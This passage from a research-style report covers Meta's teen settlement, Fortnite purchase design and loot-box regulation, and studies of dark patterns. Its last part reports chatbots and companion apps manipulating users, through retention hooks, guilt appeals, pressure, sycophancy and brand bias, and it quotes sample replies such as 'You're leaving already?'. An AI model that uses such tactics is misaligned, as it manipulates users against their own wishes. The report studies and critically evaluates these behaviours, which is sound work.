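PPC Land reports that Meta has six months from the date of the judgment to change its products, which gives it until late February 2027. Meta's announcement (2026) describes the main terms. The two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift it. A second default blocks both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Teenagers or their parents will also be able to choose a feed that the recommendation system has not personalized and turn off autoplay, but neither setting will be the default. The low adoption of Meta's earlier optional tools suggests that few will use these options.

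Meta also promises the states that it will keep teenagers' accounts private by default, a safeguard it turned down in 2020 because of a usage forecast. Most of the terms last ten years. The time limit, the night block and the muting of notifications do not apply to direct messages, where Meta had counted 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. Meta says teenagers should be able to stay in touch with friends and family.

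Within a year, Meta must also meet set standards of accuracy in telling under-13s, teenagers and adults apart. This "age assurance" matters more than any single limit, because the limits don't apply to a 14-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists the criticism that stronger age checks may endanger users' privacy and anonymity.

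An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor has access to staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

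Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified in Oakland, wants the company to be required to show results. An auditor can confirm that the two-hour limit works as described without learning whether fewer children receive sexual messages. Béjar said that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience, and that "The level of harm … cannot be what Meta says it is". Meta's 2021 block on messages supports his point, since the company announced it a year before its staff discovered how much was getting through.

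Other critics object to what the deal leaves out. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that it does not address infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. Tom McBrien of EPIC wanted action on the data practices that he said drive the harm. Others think the states went too far. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers believed several concessions would have been unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them. If they are right, legislatures may find it hard to impose the same rules on companies that have not agreed to them.

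### Why part of the deal depends on Meta's rivals

Meta agreed to stricter limits and a larger payment on the condition that its competitors accept similar duties. The settlement calls this "industry-wide adoption".

| | Without the rivals | With the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours for both apps together | 1 hour for each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
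| Duration of these two limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's payment to the multistate group | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The stricter daily limit would halve the time allowed for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who spends an hour on each app could continue to do so.

Rivals can meet the condition by signing a similar settlement, by becoming subject to a law with equivalent rules, or by adopting the rules voluntarily and letting someone verify it. Bansal and Hendrix and OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) name the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, but Meta's announcement mentions only YouTube and TikTok. Meta says the extra money, about $5.3 billion including Texas, also depends on what those two companies pay. Each would have to pay the same amount, and each payment would release half of Meta's.

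Even after rivals have met the condition of industry-wide adoption, it could also lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. If a state gives another company easier terms for comparable claims, it has to offer Meta the same terms.

These terms give YouTube and TikTok little reason to join voluntarily. Each would have to pay more than $5 billion and would lose some of its teenage users' time. If they refuse, a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can open TikTok instead. The main pressure on them comes from the attorneys general, who could sue and who now stand to gain $5 billion of Meta's money if they succeed. Two days after the settlement, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would join, according to Swift (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US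 states' deal*. In late November researchers were still calling on them to join, as Spangler (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*.

Meta publicly urged its rivals to join, even though it would have to pay about $5 billion more and accept tighter limits if they did. It may value equal restrictions that highly, or it may have expected its rivals to refuse, in which case the appeal cost nothing. The company's accounts fit the second explanation better. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion, which is roughly the present value, at 5% interest, of its guaranteed payments of $12.7 billion over ten years. The charge therefore appears to include nothing for the $5 billion that depends on its rivals joining.

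Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, write that the deal could help Meta by binding its rivals to the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact. AEI's list of criticisms includes the blunter charge of "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company has used a lawsuit to get rules that suit it. Kelly Stonelake, a whistleblower who worked at Meta for 15 years, also thought the clause could give Meta leverage over competitors. But she agreed that the industry needs a common standard, and said it was "worth asking why it took a courtroom to get Meta there."

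Meta's explanation is that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." Its announcement includes no data to support this, but the company had the same worry before the settlement. When Zuckerberg lifted the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters in 2020, an internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations and said that any restriction would probably reduce engagement "if people go elsewhere". His testimony about free expression left open whether usage played a part in that decision. The document shows that it did, but not how much.

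Competition is a weaker explanation for the delay in making teenagers' accounts private. In the quoted forecasts, the growth team worried that teenagers with private accounts would make fewer connections and so use Instagram less, which could happen even without rivals. Meta's main competitor did not hold it back either. In January 2021, before Instagram introduced its limited version for new users, TikTok made the accounts of all its users aged 13 to 15 private by default.

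## Games: purchase design in Fortnite and the regulation of loot boxes

When Meta's growth team argued against private accounts, it counted the teenagers Instagram would lose. With a free game, the company stands to lose players' spending. Fortnite, a shooting game that Epic Games launched in 2017, is free to play in most modes. Epic has earned billions of dollars from it, mainly by selling costumes and dance moves for players' characters.

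In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $520 million to settle two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. One concerned purchases players had not meant to make, and the other concerned children's privacy and a chat system that connected children with strangers. Epic settled before any court tested the allegations, and the FTC chose which internal messages to quote. The messages quoted in the purchase case still include a commercial reason for rejecting a safeguard.

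### Buying with one button

Fortnite players buy V-Bucks, the game's currency, with real money and exchange them for items. The FTC alleged that until 2018 a child could buy V-Bucks on a parent's card just by pressing buttons. Epic saved card details by default and did not ask for a PIN or security code. Its fraud and risk consultant recommended asking for the code, calling this "standard / best practice". By the time Epic followed the advice, it had billed cardholders for millions of V-Bucks transactions.

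Spending the V-Bucks was just as easy. On a PlayStation, the square button bought some items and the cross button previewed them, but for other items the two buttons swapped functions. On phones, the preview button was very close to the purchase button. Some players said the game had charged them while they were waking it from sleep mode. Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges.

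One employee called the lack of a confirmation screen "a bit of a dark UX [user experience] pattern". Epic rejected the screen, and the FTC says one reason was that it would reduce "impulse purchases". The agency quotes only those two words and does not list the other reasons, but the quote shows that Epic considered the effect on sales.

A confirmation screen stops both accidental and impulsive purchases. If a test had shown that the screen cut sales by 10%, Epic could not have told from that number how many of the lost sales were accidental. Refund requests would have helped Epic separate the two kinds of purchase, but only if players could find the refund button.

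### Refunds and locked accounts

The employee who helped design the refund process said he had put the link in an obscure place in an "attempt to obfuscate the existence of the feature". He reported that "not a single player found this option" in the latest round of user testing and asked whether he should make it easier to find. A superior answered, "it is perfect where it is at." This exchange is much stronger evidence of intent than a confusing button layout, which may be the result of carelessness. Epic had tested the refund link, knew that players weren't finding it, and left it where it was.

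Customers who disputed a charge with their card company could lose their accounts, along with everything they had bought. Someone with $1,000 worth of items risked losing them all by disputing a $20 charge. Even when Epic unlocked an account, it warned the customer that another dispute could lead to a lifetime ban.

In its reply, *Epic FTC Settlement and moving beyond long-standing industry practices*, Epic Games calls these locks a common way to prevent fraud. That is plausible, since thieves who use stolen cards also cause payment disputes. But the old policy also locked honest customers' accounts, and Epic says it has since restored thousands of accounts.

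### Voice chat on by default

Fortnite matched children with strangers and left voice and text chat on for everybody. In August 2017, weeks after the launch, Epic's director of user experience urged its leaders to "avoid voice chat or have it opt-in at the very least", according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022). Epic nevertheless added voice chat that October to Battle Royale, a mode for up to 100 players. Within two weeks, a well-known gamer verbally harassed a young player in front of an online audience of thousands.

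The user-experience team tried again in June 2018. Its research showed that most people did not use voice chat when playing with strangers. The team's lead researcher also pointed to Riot Games, another developer, which had made text chat opt-in and seen the same amount of chat with less abuse. Epic's leaders praised the work as "very well-researched and thoughtful", but the team "got no traction".

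Players could turn off voice chat, but the switch was hard to find. One Fortnite programmer described watching a ten-year-old nephew play with the television muted because the family had found no other way to silence strangers.

In a statement in the FTC's *Epic Games, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023), Commissioner Christine Wilson cites court records of three men who had used Fortnite to reach children for sexual purposes.

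The evidence that engagement caused this failure is weaker than in the Instagram case. The complaint quotes no forecast of lost users or revenue, and the team's own research suggested that an opt-in would have little downside. An employee who had helped create Fortnite wrote that better chat controls were something "the company generally has weak will to pursue". Neglect could therefore explain the decision just as well as commercial pressure.

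### The settlements and what Epic changed

The privacy case ended with a $275 million penalty. Epic must keep voice and text chat off for children and teenagers unless a parent or the teenager turns it on. It must also undergo an outside privacy assessment every two years for twenty years, according to ZwillGen, a law firm.

Under the purchase settlement, Epic paid $245 million for refunds. The order, which also lasts twenty years, bars Epic from charging people without their express consent or locking them out for disputing a charge. By the end of June 2025, the agency had issued nearly $200 million in about 1.6 million payments (FTC, 2025), or roughly $125 each. The FTC had put the unauthorized charges at "hundreds of millions of dollars", so Epic may have kept some of that money even after paying. Axios' *Epic Games fined $520 million in FTC's Fortnite privacy case* (2022) called the affair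 "an expensive embarrassment that the company could afford".

Epic now asks players whether to save their card details and requires them to hold down a button to buy an item, a form of the confirmation step it had earlier rejected. Players can also cancel purchases instantly and request refunds themselves. Epic also says that in September 2022 it set chat to "Nobody" by default for players under 18, although the government's complaint, filed that December, describes the open defaults as still in place.

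Epic argues that the laws had not changed but "their application has evolved", so long-standing industry practices were no longer good enough. That is a fair defense of saving card details, which many online shops do. It is less convincing as a defense of not requiring the card's security code, because Epic's own consultant had told it what standard practice was.

### How a loot box works

Epic also removed paid loot boxes from Fortnite's Save the World mode in 2019. A loot box is a paid item whose contents the game picks at random. Depending on the game, it may be called a card pack, a prize wheel or a "gacha" pull, a term that comes from Japanese capsule-toy machines. Players can see the price of each attempt but not how much they will have to spend to get the item they want.

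Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing a particular costume, regardless of what earlier boxes contained. If p is the chance per box, a player needs 1/p boxes on average, which here means 100 boxes, or $200. Many games add a guarantee, known to players as a "pity" system, so that a player who keeps losing is certain to win on a set try. With a guarantee on box N, the average number of boxes falls to

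(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p.

This formula adds up the chances that the player will have to open each box. She always opens the first, opens the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on up to box N. If N is 90, she opens 59.5 boxes on average. The table assumes that everyone keeps buying until they get the costume.

| | No guarantee | Guarantee on box 90 |
|---|---|---|
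| Average cost | $200 | $119 |
| Half of players pay no more than | $138 | $138 |
| The unluckiest tenth pay | $460 or more | $180 |

Without a guarantee, about 37% of players who stop after spending $200 have not won the costume. The guarantee protects unlucky players from the largest bills, but it also gives them a reason to continue. After 60 losing boxes in a game without a guarantee, a player needs another 100 on average and may decide to quit. With the guarantee, she needs at most 30 more, and the average is 26, which costs about $52. If the offer expires and her count resets first, she loses that progress.

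### Loot boxes and problem gambling

*Video Game Loot Boxes Are Linked to Problem Gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers about their spending and their gambling. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Gambling severity accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot-box spending (η² = 0.054), compared with 0.4% for spending on other in-game items. The difference suggests that chance matters, because a general tendency to overspend should affect both kinds of purchase.

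Later work has found a link of similar size. *Loot Boxes, Problem Gambling and Problem Video Gaming* (Spicer et al., 2022) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.27 between buying loot boxes and problem gambling. This is a small to moderate relationship, in which the two share about 7% of their variation. It does not imply that a typical buyer has a gambling problem.

Even a modest correlation can matter a great deal to revenue if a few people do most of the spending. *Secondary Analysis of Loot Box Data* (Close et al., 2021) combined surveys that included 7,767 buyers. The top 5% each spent more than $100 a month and together accounted for about half of the total. Roughly a third of them scored in the range for problem gambling, and higher spenders did not consistently have higher incomes. The figures are self-reported, and people may misremember what they spent, but game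 companies hold the exact amounts.

Researchers disagree about why loot box spending and gambling are linked. Loot boxes may lead people to gamble, people who already gamble may find loot boxes attractive, or a trait such as impulsiveness may drive both. *The Gamblers of the Future?* (Brooks and Clark, 2023) followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to take up gambling. This order of events fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the third, because impulsive people might try loot boxes before they try gambling.

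There is some reason to regulate loot boxes whether they cause gambling problems or mainly attract people who already have them. In the first case, a safeguard could prevent some of those problems. In the second, companies are earning a large share of their revenue from vulnerable customers. The distinction matters more for deciding whom to protect, since a ban for minors makes the most sense if early exposure does lasting damage.

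### Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain

Belgium tried the strictest approach. In 2018 its gambling regulator concluded that paid loot boxes broke existing gambling law, which carries fines of up to €800,000 and possible prison sentences. Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency for its FIFA football games there, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games. Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and reported in *Breaking Ban* (2023) that 82 still sold random rewards.

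Xiao's count shows that Belgian iPhone users could still buy loot boxes in most of the top games four years after the regulator had declared them illegal. It also suggests that the companies that obeyed lost sales to those that did not. But it does not quite show that the ban achieved nothing, because it leaves out console games and companies that left. When a company withdraws a game to comply with the law, another game takes its place among the 100 highest-grossing.

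In 2019 the Dutch regulator tried to enforce gambling law by ordering Electronic Arts to change the FIFA card packs or face penalties of up to €10 million. The country's highest administrative court overturned the order in March 2022 because it regarded the packs as part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance. The ruling made it hard to use gambling law against loot boxes in the Netherlands, regardless of how much players spent on them.

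Britain decided in 2022 not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes and asked the industry to regulate itself. A year later the trade association Ukie published eleven principles, including that companies should tell players about loot boxes and their odds and prevent under-18s from buying them without a parent's approval. Companies had until July 2024 to comply. *Non-compliance with and Non-enforcement of UK Loot Box Industry Self-regulation on the Apple App Store* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) reports that companies failed to follow the principles and that the principles were not enforced.

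Earlier studies by Xiao and colleagues show the weakness of disclosure rules. Of the top iPhone games in Britain with loot boxes, 64% disclosed the odds, although Apple required all of them to do so. In China, where the law required disclosure, 95.6% did, but only 5.5% of the games put the odds where players would easily see them.

Since June 2026, PEGI, the rating system used in much of Europe, has given games that sell paid random items an age rating of at least 16 (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). This raised the rating of EA Sports FC, the successor to FIFA, from 3. The label gives parents a clearer warning, but it does not limit what a player can spend.

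### The United States and Brazil

In January 2025 the FTC reached a $20 million settlement with Cognosphere, the company behind the role-playing game Genshin Impact. The agency alleged that the company had misled players about the odds and real cost of winning rare prizes. The order bars the company from selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The company must also disclose odds and exchange rates, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money as well as with virtual currency. Cognosphere said that many of the allegations were inaccurate. The order binds only Cognosphere, so competitors can wait before changing their own practices.

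Like exchange rates, guarantees can obscure a price. Genshin Impact guarantees a prize of the top rank, but it may not be the one a player wants. In the $2 example, suppose that a top prize has a 50% chance of being the wrong one, and that after a wrong one the next top prize is certain to be right. The average cost of the wanted item then rises from $119 to $179, and the maximum doubles to $360.

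New York has sued Valve, the company that makes Counter-Strike, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. Players can sell the items they win for credit on Valve's marketplace, which makes it harder to argue that the prizes have no value outside the game. But packs of collectible cards also contain random items that buyers can resell, so a court would need to explain why the law treats the two differently.

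A Brazilian child-protection law that took effect in March 2026 bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a card pack meets an older definition of gambling, which was the obstacle in the Netherlands. Fines can reach 50 million reais, about $9 million, for each violation. Belgium's experience is a reason to wait for compliance data before calling the law a success.

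### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. A year earlier, the European Parliament had asked for such a law to deal with loot boxes in a non-binding resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

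The proposal described in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s. It would also ban selling minors competitive advantages or faster progress, and would disable virtual currencies for them unless a parent approves. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to publish the odds and let every player turn the boxes off.

Games would also have to show prices in real money. If €20 buys 2,000 coins plus 800 bonus coins, a seller who counts the bonus could list a 1,000-coin item at €7.14. The draft excludes such bonuses from the calculation, so the displayed price would be €10. For a loot box, this would still be the price of one attempt, not of the prize.

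The ban for minors applies if a game is directed at them or if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. Companies would not have to collect extra personal data to determine players' ages. That protects privacy, but it also rewards companies for not knowing. Epic's case shows how this can work. In 2018 Microsoft insisted that Epic block Xbox accounts labeled as belonging to children from playing with users of other consoles. Epic complied, but the Department of Justice alleged that it otherwise acted as though it did not know these players were children.

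Age ratings would count as evidence of whom a game targets. Two European industry associations believe that the draft would in practice treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at children. If they are right, a game that sells card packs would now get a PEGI 16 rating because of the packs, and that rating would help make them illegal. Petrov points out that publishers would need a PEGI 18 rating to keep selling the packs. A publisher might find it cheaper to seek that rating than to redesign the game, even if the same teenagers kept playing.

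The same associations call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", and a German one objects that it treats 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike. The trade journalist Steininger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, says the outcry arose because the proposal would regulate the core of the free-to-play business. Other critics want the proposal to go further, and some accuse the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

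### What compliance costs a company

Publishing odds is cheap, and it won't reduce a company's revenue much if few players read them. Even a careful reader who sees "1%" may not realize that one buyer in ten will need 230 boxes or more. A more useful disclosure would give the average cost of getting the wanted item and the cost for an unlucky player, as in the table above. Companies have less reason to volunteer those figures because those are the most likely to deter buyers.

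The planned off switch for adults has a similar weakness, because few people may use it, as with Instagram's optional safeguards. Some heavy spenders would probably welcome a way to turn loot boxes off, but they would have to recognize a problem before looking for one. Turning loot boxes off by default would reach many more people, and companies would lose more money.

A ban takes away all the revenue, so the incentive to ignore it is stronger. A company deciding on purely financial grounds would compare the revenue from a feature with the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a company in Belgium faced a 1% chance of an €800,000 fine, the expected cost would be €8,000, and it would profit from breaking the law if its game earned more than that from loot boxes. Raising the chance of a fine to 50% would increase the expected cost to €400,000 without changing the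 maximum fine.

The EU's proposal would increase penalties and let the Commission itself investigate companies in the largest cross-border cases and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A separate enforcement reform accompanies the Act, according to *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026). National authorities would still have to handle smaller cases, and similar bodies took no action against most of the top iPhone games in Belgium.

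App stores could enforce the rules more easily than governments, because they can refuse to list a game. But Apple takes a commission on purchases in iPhone games, so it also loses money when a game removes its loot boxes. This may help explain why so many games failed to comply with its disclosure rule, although a shortage of reviewers could have the same effect.

How much a company resists also depends on what else it can sell. Epic gave up random boxes in Save the World three years before the settlement, when it was already earning billions from costumes and other items that players could see before buying. A publisher that depends on card packs would first have to replace that income, so it has good reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbying, or accept a higher age rating, before giving them up.

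## Experiments on manipulative design, from shopping sites to chatbots

The FTC's case against Epic showed that players struggled with the purchase buttons and the refund link, but it did not show how many sales the confusing design produced. Researchers have measured such effects in experiments, first with web pages and later with chatbots.

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Most dark patterns on websites fall into a few classes. Obstruction makes it hard to do something the company doesn't want, as when a service lets people delete their accounts only from a desktop computer. Nagging repeats a request the user has already refused, such as a prompt to turn on notifications that returns every time an app opens. Emotional pressure attaches shame or guilt to refusing, for example with a button that reads "No, I like paying full price". *Dark Patterns at Scale*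 (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) describes two more classes: hidden information, such as extra charges that a shop reveals only at the end of checkout, and false urgency, such as a "limited-time" discount that restarts each time the page reloads.

### Shopping sites

Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 11,000 popular shopping sites, opened product pages, put items in the cart and went to the checkout. It saved the text and grouped similar phrases, which the researchers then checked for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sites, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true share was probably higher, because the program collected only text and missed dark patterns that relied on color or layout. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns.

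The crawl established that dark patterns were common in 2019, but not that they worked. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested that by offering Americans a fictitious data protection and identity theft plan. One group had a plain choice between accepting and declining. A mild design marked the "accept" button as recommended and put extra screens in the way of anyone who wanted to refuse. An aggressive design added pages about identity theft that people could not skip straight away. Strahilevitz (2022) gave these results to California's privacy regulator:

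| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the two columns implies that about one person in eight quit the experiment when shown the aggressive design, while very few quit over the mild one. Out of 1,000 people, about 140 more accept with the mild design than with the neutral one. The aggressive design adds another 120 acceptances, but roughly 120 people quit. Those who stayed also resented the aggressive design, while the mild one caused no comparable backlash.

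Mild designs therefore matter most commercially. A company that needs its customers to come back can get more than half the gain while losing little goodwill, and it will receive few complaints that might make it reconsider. In an A/B test with complaints as a guardrail metric, the aggressive design might well fail and the mild one pass. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones, so the people who pay because of it may be those with the least money to spare.

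### Scoring chatbot replies

A chatbot writes its text only in reply to a user, so a crawler cannot collect its dark patterns in advance. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead sent 660 prompts to 14 language models. They wrote some prompts by hand to provoke manipulative replies, had language models produce more in the same style, and reviewed the results. In one prompt, a user asks the chatbot to talk every day because it seems friendly. Meta's Llama 3 70B answered that it would be "delighted", while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus said it could not commit to that.

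Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also graded the replies. Each checked every reply for the dark pattern in question. GPT-4o flagged 48% of replies, which is the headline result, while Gemini flagged 43% and Claude 32%.

Three people also labeled a sample of the replies, and Kran and colleagues report how often each grader agreed with them. It is possible to work backward from those agreement rates to the approximate share that the human raters flagged, shown in the last column here:

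| Category | What counts | GPT-4o grader | Claude grader | Human raters (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it | 79% | 49% | 53% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 49% | 67% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content | 55% | 56% | 49% |
| Anthropomorphization | Writing as if it were a person | 35% | 18% | 27% |
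| Brand bias | Favoring its own maker's products | 29% | 15% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to suit the user's beliefs | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Average | | 48% | 32% | 36% |

The grader behind the headline figure therefore flagged manipulative design more often than the human raters did, especially brand bias, which it reported about twice as often. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Every Claude model had a lower average rate than every model from another company, whichever grader did the scoring, so the difference was not just due to a Claude grader favoring Claude models.

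User retention is the category most closely related to engagement pressure. As graded by GPT-4o, its rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. However, these prompts come from users who say they are lonely or ask for a friend. A warm answer may be kindness rather than an attempt to keep the user engaged, and a grader that sees a single reply has little evidence to tell which it is.

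The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation, cites the result as a sign that such behavior is common, but a stress test can't establish that. Kran and colleagues also overreach when they conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. They tested what the models wrote, and a biased answer can have causes other than deliberate design.

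All 14 models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the scores are now of historical interest. Newer benchmarks also use different methods. *CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several turns of conversation, on the grounds that static tests differ too much from real use. ImpactBench uses simulated conversations to examine how replies affect people, according to *AI Watchdog*. DarkBench can identify a clingy reply, but it does not measure whether the reply makes anyone stay longer.

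### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when users say goodbye and how those replies affect users. They chose this moment because the user's wish is unusually clear. They first found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

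The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the authors read 200 replies from each app and marked the manipulative ones:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

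The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, which they included in the study as a contrast. With Flourish, the average is 31%. The abstract of an April 2026 talk, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives the result as "over one-third".

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the character would suffer, pressed the user for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the character refused permission to leave or described holding the user back. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

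Revenue does not neatly explain the differences between apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Flourish had neither ads nor paid extras, which fits the idea that commercial pressure matters, but it is only one app and its makers built it for mental health.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. That experiment used a plainer neutral reply than the first.

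| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intent to leave the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
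| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The reported figure of "up to 14×" refers to the hook, which raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because people normally leave almost at once. In absolute terms, the hook added 82 seconds and just over three messages.

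In a third experiment, with 1,160 participants, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations from the first experiment that had continued after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite.

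The forceful replies, which used restraint, neglect or pressure, all raised people's intent to leave the app, but the hook and "You're leaving already?" had no significant effect on it. At the checkout, the aggressive design sold more than the mild one, but in conversation the hook kept people longest and caused no measurable backlash, so a company would have no commercial reason to choose a harsher reply. An A/B test of engagement would favor the hook, and a guardrail metric for cancellations probably wouldn't stop it.

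De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data are slightly more encouraging, since participants rated even the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed the manipulation but not held it against the company. The 2026 abstract adds that curiosity was less effective at keeping people engaged when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. Awareness may therefore offer some protection, although *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users who recognized manipulative designs still reported being influenced by them.

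### What short experiments can miss

The participants were paid and had instructions to say goodbye and wait for Jessie's response. Some may have answered an odd message to make sure they had finished the task. They had also never talked to Jessie before. Someone who hears "one more thing" every evening may learn to ignore it, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. But guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same character for months, a possibility that De Freitas and colleagues raise. A 15-minute experiment could therefore overstate the effect of the hook and understate the effect of the guilt appeals.

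The figures for intent to leave are weaker evidence than those for messages, because they record what people expected to do about an app that did not exist. To measure how many users actually leave, a researcher would need an app company's retention data for users who had received different goodbyes.

The audit used two human judges, which avoids the problem of an automated grader that flags too much, but the judges had also devised the categories. Their close agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently. An outsider might still not consider "You're leaving already?" manipulative, since friends say it too. Excluding all replies of that kind lowers the rate for the five commercial apps from 37% to about 25%, so the main finding does not depend on them.

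### How far the findings carry over

Some website dark patterns have no equivalent in a chatbot's replies. Kran and colleagues compared their test's categories with 16 known patterns and found that the test did not cover nine of them. Hidden costs and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, for example, are found in the app rather than in the chatbot's replies, and inspectors can look for them as they would on any website.

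The nine also included shaming people for refusing, because the researchers thought that chatbots rarely used this kind of emotional manipulation. A few months later, the farewell study found guilt appeals in several companion apps. Both may be right about the systems they tested, because DarkBench examined general models without the instructions and characters that a finished product adds, and those additions can change how a model answers. So a model that does well on such a test may still behave badly inside a companion app.

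Chatbot conversations are also harder to inspect than a web page. A website usually shows the same button to everyone, and one screenshot is enough to prove that it exists. With a chatbot, an investigator has to estimate how often it gives manipulative replies. Character.AI gave 53 manipulative replies out of 200, which is consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 33%. That range applies only to the conversations that GPT-4o held. A lonely user with a long history might get different answers, and the company could replace the model the next day. The company can measure the rate much more accurately because it has everyone's conversations.

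Motive is also harder to establish for chatbots. A person decides where a button goes, so there may be a message explaining why, as there was for Epic's refund link. A chatbot may write "You're leaving already?" because its developer told it to keep people talking, or because training rewarded replies that did so. It may also have learned the phrase from ordinary human conversation, or be playing a possessive character. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish which of these explains the replies they collected, or whether the apps' designers knew how common such replies were.

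A company can therefore end up with a dark pattern that nobody there chose. That weakens any claim that it manipulated users on purpose, but once the company learns what its product is doing, leaving the replies in place is a decision. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200, which suggests that a company can avoid them.

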